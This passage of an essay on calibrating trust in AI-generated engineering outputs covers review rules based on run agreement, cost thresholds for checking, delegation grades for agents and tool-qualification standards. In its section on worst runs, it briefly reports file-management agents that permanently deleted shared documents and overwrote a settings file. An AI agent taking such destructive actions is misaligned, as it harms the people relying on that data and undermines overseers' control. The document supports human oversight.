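Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code than with code written by people. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about both kinds of code changes. About 65% initially trusted the AI's changes less. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 44% said they would block an AI's change, compared with 19% for a person's. Respondents also put less weight on test coverage for AI code and more on working through the critical cases themselves.

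Engineers may be less strict in practice. The reviewers that Yu and colleagues followed approved more AI-written code over time. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them code with an assistant. The engineers trusted security-critical code about as much as routine code. None put a security requirement in their first prompt, not even those who had just explained the relevant risks in the interview.

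People may rely on a system as much as before even when they trust it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that shows which claims in an AI's answer are supported by evidence. The 26 people who tried it said they trusted the AI less, but their reliance on it didn't change significantly. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest change. Still, operational trust, meaning what an organisation lets a system do and with how much review, needs a rule that doesn't depend on how people feel about the system.

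### Predictability in older research

In the late 1980s, Bonnie Muir adapted a theory of trust between people to trust in machines. The theory says trust begins with predictability (the other party behaves as before), grows into dependability (they can be relied on when it matters) and ends in faith about situations that haven't come up yet. A repeated-run test would test the first stage. But when Muir and Neville Moray had people operate a simulated pasteurisation plant in the 1990s, the operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. The trust of Copilot's users seems to depend mainly on perceived competence too.

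John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*, is still the standard reference. They list predictability as part of a machine's performance, alongside its reliability and ability. People also judge a machine by its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it to do). Lee and See's goal is calibrated trust, which matches what the machine can do. Miscalibrated trust leads people to use a machine where it fails or ignore one that works.

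Measuring consistency can help engineers calibrate their trust even if it doesn't improve the system, because they can learn which tasks not to delegate to a system that gives split answers. Lee and See also wanted trust to be specific, so that a person trusts one function of a machine more than another. The engineers who trusted security code as much as boilerplate did not make this distinction. A repeated-run test that reports results by type of task would give them a reason to make it.

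### Showing people inconsistent answers

Very few experiments have shown people inconsistent AI answers and measured whether they still relied on them. In one that Bappy and colleagues cite, 252 people guessed which European country had the most Nobel laureates in science, then read one, two or three AI-written passages on the question. Some of the passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others wrongly named Germany. These are the results for people whose first guess differed from the answer most of their passages gave:

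| Passages | Switched to the passages' answer |
|---|---|
| One | 14 of 15 |
| Two or three, all agreeing | 40 of 42 |
| Three, one disagreeing, majority right | 27 of 38 |
| Three, one disagreeing, majority wrong | 11 of 16 |

Agreement between passages couldn't make people much more compliant, because nearly everyone already followed a single passage. One dissenting passage made them more cautious, but it discouraged them from following a correct majority (71% switched) about as much as a wrong one (69%). The groups are small and everyone answered the same question, but the result suggests that seeing disagreement makes people doubt the answer without helping them tell whether it is right.

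*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of contradictions inside a single answer. The study gave 308 people hard factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI system. People went along with wrong answers 83% of the time when the explanation was consistent, and still did so 70% of the time when it contradicted itself. For example, one answer said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that came to about half. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't assigned contradictions at random, so part of the gap may come from those three questions.

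Neither experiment included engineers or showed participants how many of the five runs agreed, so we can't assume that showing engineers an agreement rate will lead them to check the right things.

### Turning agreement into a rule

An organisation can instead decide in advance which results someone must check. Suppose a system does 1,000 design tasks three times each. The runs agree on 600 tasks, and 75 of those answers are wrong. They disagree on the other 400, and for 175 of those the answer an engineer would otherwise have used is wrong. These rates come from the earlier example, in which runs agreed on 30% of wrong answers.

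If engineers review only the 400, then 75 errors get through. To decide whether to check the other 600 as well, let *c* be the cost of one check and *L* the loss from one undetected error, and assume that a check finds every error. Checking the 600 costs 600*c* and saves 75*L*, so it pays whenever

*c* < 75*L*/600 = *L*/8

One check has to cost less than an eighth of one undetected error. The same sum for the 400 tasks gives 175*L*/400, or about 0.44*L*. There are therefore three possible policies:

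- If a check costs less than an eighth of an undetected error, check everything.
- If it costs between 0.125 and 0.44 of an undetected error, check only the tasks on which runs disagree.
- If it costs more than that, check nothing.

Agreement between runs changes what the engineer should do only in the middle case. In the other two, the extra runs waste money, at least for deciding what to review. They are worth most when a check costs exactly a quarter as much as an undetected error. Without them, the engineer would know only that a quarter of all answers are wrong, and would lose 250*L* whether she checked everything or nothing. Checking only the disagreements cuts the loss to 175*L*. The 75*L* saved has to cover 2,000 extra runs, so each run must cost less than about 4% of the cost of an undetected error. A beam calculation easily meets this limit, but a six-hour agent run may not.

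Real checks miss some errors. If a check finds only 80% of them, the threshold for checking the 600 drops from an eighth to a tenth. Checking also takes up a growing share of engineers' time. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers twice, six months apart, and found that 82% reported spending less time writing code and that work had shifted from creating code towards verifying it. An estimate of *c* should therefore include the other work that reviewers don't get to because they are checking.

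### How severity changes the answer

The table gives the total cost of checks, at an assumed $40 each, and undetected errors over the 1,000 tasks, excluding the cost of the runs.

| Cost of one undetected error | Check nothing | Check the 400 | Check all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | **$12,500** | $19,750 | $40,000 |
| $200 | $50,000 | **$31,000** | $40,000 |
| $1,000 | $250,000 | $91,000 | **$40,000** |
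| $100,000 | $25 million | $7.5 million | **$40,000** |

Every row has the same system and the same agreement rate. At 60% agreement, engineers could be justified in checking none of the outputs for a web page mock-up but all of the outputs used on a hospital floor.

*L* has to be the average loss, which can be very different from the typical one. Suppose 74 of the 75 undetected errors are beams one size too big, which waste $200 of steel each, and the last is a beam that is too weak and costs $1 million to fix. At the typical loss of $200, a check is worth at most $25, but the average loss is about $13,500, which justifies paying up to about $1,700. An engineer who estimates *L* from a few small mistakes she remembers will check far too little.

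Engineers can often tell in advance which tasks could go badly wrong. Suppose 60 of the 600 agreed tasks are main structural members, where an error costs $100,000, and an error on any other task costs $200. If the error rate is the same for all 600, the engineer should check the 60 and the 400 disagreements, and accept the other 540 unchecked. This costs about $32,000, compared with $40,000 for checking everything and about $780,000 for checking only the disagreements. Sorting tasks by consequence saves more here than any improvement to the agreement rate would.

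### Three grades of delegation

The same logic applies to what a system is allowed to do. V and colleagues give the example of a patch that fixes a failing test. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the main question is whether it is correct and fits the surrounding code. If an agent commits the same patch without review, consistency matters more, because the agent will also make its next decision unsupervised. The severity of a failure matters more too, because nobody will notice a subtle error until the program fails in use.

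Rabanser and colleagues also tie the reliability an agent needs to how independently it works, and suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to live work. In practice, there could be three grades:

| Grade | pass^k on representative tasks | Worst run | Independent check | Permission ends when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | Not needed; drafts only have to save time | Can be bad, since nobody uses a draft as it stands | The engineer's own calculation | Fixing drafts takes longer than starting afresh |
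| Act after review | High enough that reviewers aren't mostly correcting errors | An error that a reviewer would recognise and somebody could undo | A person who checks the inputs as well as the result | A serious error gets past review, or reviewers miss planted errors |
| Act alone within limits | High for *k* equal to the number of similar jobs between audits | Nothing the organisation couldn't reverse or afford | Code or a solver, plus random audits by a person | The system breaks a limit, an audit finds a serious error, or the system changes |

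For the beam job, "draft only" means the system proposes an IPE 270 and the engineer sizes the beam herself. At the second grade, the system enters the beam in the building model once she has approved both the size and the assumed load. At the third, it might size office-floor beams between 3 and 9 metres without her approval, if the brief includes the load and a separate program confirms the bending strength. It would still not be allowed to order steel.

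*k* should match the number of similar tasks completed between human audits. If a person audits the work after every 20 similar beams, the relevant score is pass^20, and 99% accuracy on every beam gives only 82%, as with the 20-beam floor earlier. The organisation can then improve the system, audit more often or accept that about one batch in five will contain an error. The number of runs needed to demonstrate this reliability grows quickly, as described earlier.

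Engineers need to look at the worst run separately because averages hide it. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that are both 80% accurate. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder. The other has permanently deleted shared documents twice and once overwrote a settings file that took engineers hours to rebuild. Their severity score doesn't separate such cases as well as it should. It counts a minor violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1, then averages over the tasks with violations. An agent with 100 minor violations averages 0.25. If one of those violations were instead the deletion of a client's whole archive, the average would be 0.2575.

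Testing can't rule out a rare disaster. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 runs without a catastrophe show only that the rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean almost ten a month for an agent that does 1,000 jobs a month. Taking away the agent's ability to delete files is much easier than trying to rule out such disasters by testing. Some of the engineers that Bappy and colleagues interviewed had started restricting their agents' permissions without any guidance from their employers. An organisation that writes those limits down doesn't have to rely on each engineer to think of them.

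The grade also depends on where the output goes. V and colleagues point out that in a chain of agents, an assumption that was harmless in a design discussion becomes part of the product once another agent writes code that depends on it. Similarly, if a purchasing agent orders steel based on the beam system's drafts, the beam system is in effect acting alone, even though it only drafts.

A system that loses permission should drop to the grade below until someone finds the cause and repeats the test. Engineers will be more willing to downgrade a system than to ban it, because downgrading is less disruptive.

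### How aviation and car makers treat software tools

For decades, aircraft and car manufacturers have had to decide how far to trust software that helps build other software. Their rules depend on whether a tool's error could reach the product unnoticed.

In aviation, the rules are in DO-330, a 2011 companion to the main standard for flight software, DO-178C. A tool needs qualification, meaning formal evidence that it works as intended, only if it replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output. Qualification has five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A program that generates code for the most critical flight software can put an error directly into the aircraft, so it needs TQL-1. A testing tool that can only miss an error needs TQL-5. If engineers also use that tool's results to justify skipping other checks, the requirement rises to TQL-4 for the two most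 critical classes of software.

ISO 26262, the standard for safety-related electronics in cars, bases tool qualification on whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one, and on how likely another step is to prevent or catch that error. A tool needs no qualification if it can do no such harm or if someone will almost certainly catch its errors. Other tools must be qualified, and the requirements are stricter when the part they help build is more dangerous. A good record of past use can count as evidence, but only for the same version of the tool, which makes it hard to rely on for a hosted model that changes without notice.

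On this reasoning, engineers can use a language model whose output varies as long as they fully verify that output. A tool whose output nobody checks gets no exemption for being repeatable. Repeatability mattered more under DO-178C's predecessor, DO-178B, which allowed qualification only for deterministic tools, defined as those that give the same output for the same input in the same environment. In 2003 the Federal Aviation Administration advised that this reading was too strict for most tools, and that their output could vary if the applicant showed that every possible variation was correct. It kept the strict reading for tools that affect the final program on the aircraft.

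Nobody can show that every possible output of a language model is correct, and five matching runs fall far short of showing it, but engineers can check each output they use. Variation between runs then matters much less, because an output that fails the check never reaches the product.

The same reasoning shows a problem with using agreement to skip reviews. In the 1,000-task example, engineers use the software that compares runs as a checking tool and rely on it to leave 600 results unread. It misses 75 of the 250 errors, or 30%, so a car maker would struggle to argue that errors almost certainly get caught. These standards don't apply to an ordinary floor beam, but an engineer who wants to accept matching answers without review should be able to say what else would catch the 75 missed errors.

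### Gaming the target

A team can easily meet a consistency target without improving anything. It can store the first answer to each prompt and return it every time, drop the difficult tasks from the test, or compare beam sizes when it should compare loads. A system that recommends an oversized IPE 600 for every floor would have a perfect agreement rate, and most of its beams would be safe.

A team can also do this by accident. Suppose somebody lowers the temperature in the 1,000-task example to make the system steadier. Accuracy stays at 75%, but runs now agree on 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones:

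| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which runs agree | 600 | 875 |
| Tasks to review | 400 | 125 |
| Errors that get through | 75 | 200 |

A manager who sees only the first two rows will think the change was a clear success. To get the data for the third row, someone has to check a sample of the answers that agreed across repeated prompts.

Besides gaming, Rabanser and colleagues worry that organisations could use good scores to justify deploying an agent too early. The best protection against both is to make the error rate among accepted results the main target and use consistency to help explain that rate. Whoever sets the target should also choose the tasks and the matching criterion, and keep some tasks hidden from the team that builds the system.

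### Complacency

Even an accurate consistency score can make people careless. Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them repeat the tasks using follow-up prompts such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". Of 47 repeated tasks, people's confidence rose on 19 and fell on 8, but they changed their final answer on only 3. One reason they gave for their added confidence was that ChatGPT had given the same answer several times. The group was small and some of the added confidence came from seeing sources, but an engineer who reruns a prompt for reassurance risks becoming more confident just because the answer repeats.

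*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what it takes for people to notice that an AI assistant is giving bad advice. People discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant that always argued for the right answer in some groups and always for the wrong answer in others.

| | Followed the always-right assistant | Followed the always-wrong assistant |
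|---|---|---|
| Told the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Not told | 38% | 48% |

People learned quickly when they got feedback, but without it they followed the always-wrong assistant at least as often as the always-right one. The researchers chose questions that people find hard and told the assistant to be persuasive, so an engineer working in her own field would probably do better. But consistent errors affect a reviewer in the same way as the assistant in the bottom right of the table. They don't look unusual, so she discovers them only if somebody tells her the right answer.

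A rule that sends only disagreements to reviewers makes this worse. Reviewers get plenty of feedback on the 400 tasks where the runs disagree and none on the 600 where they agree, so they can't learn that one in eight of those agreed answers is wrong. They won't learn it from the building either, because a beam with its safety factors missing may never carry its full design load and so may stand for decades.

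So somebody has to create the feedback, for example by checking accepted results at random. If one in eight results is wrong, checking 24 of the 600 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one error and costs $960 at $40 a check. Organisations can also plant a few known errors in the review queue, such as the IPE 240 without safety factors, and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed.

Both measures have to continue after the system has done well for a while. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people rely on an AI more when checking its output takes a lot of effort, and a long run of good results makes every check look like wasted effort. Bappy and colleagues point to research on automation in which people grew more biased towards trusting a tool as it performed well on average, which made them more likely to miss its occasional failures.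 A fixed number of audits each month, which nobody can cancel just because the last few found nothing, protects against this with little effort.
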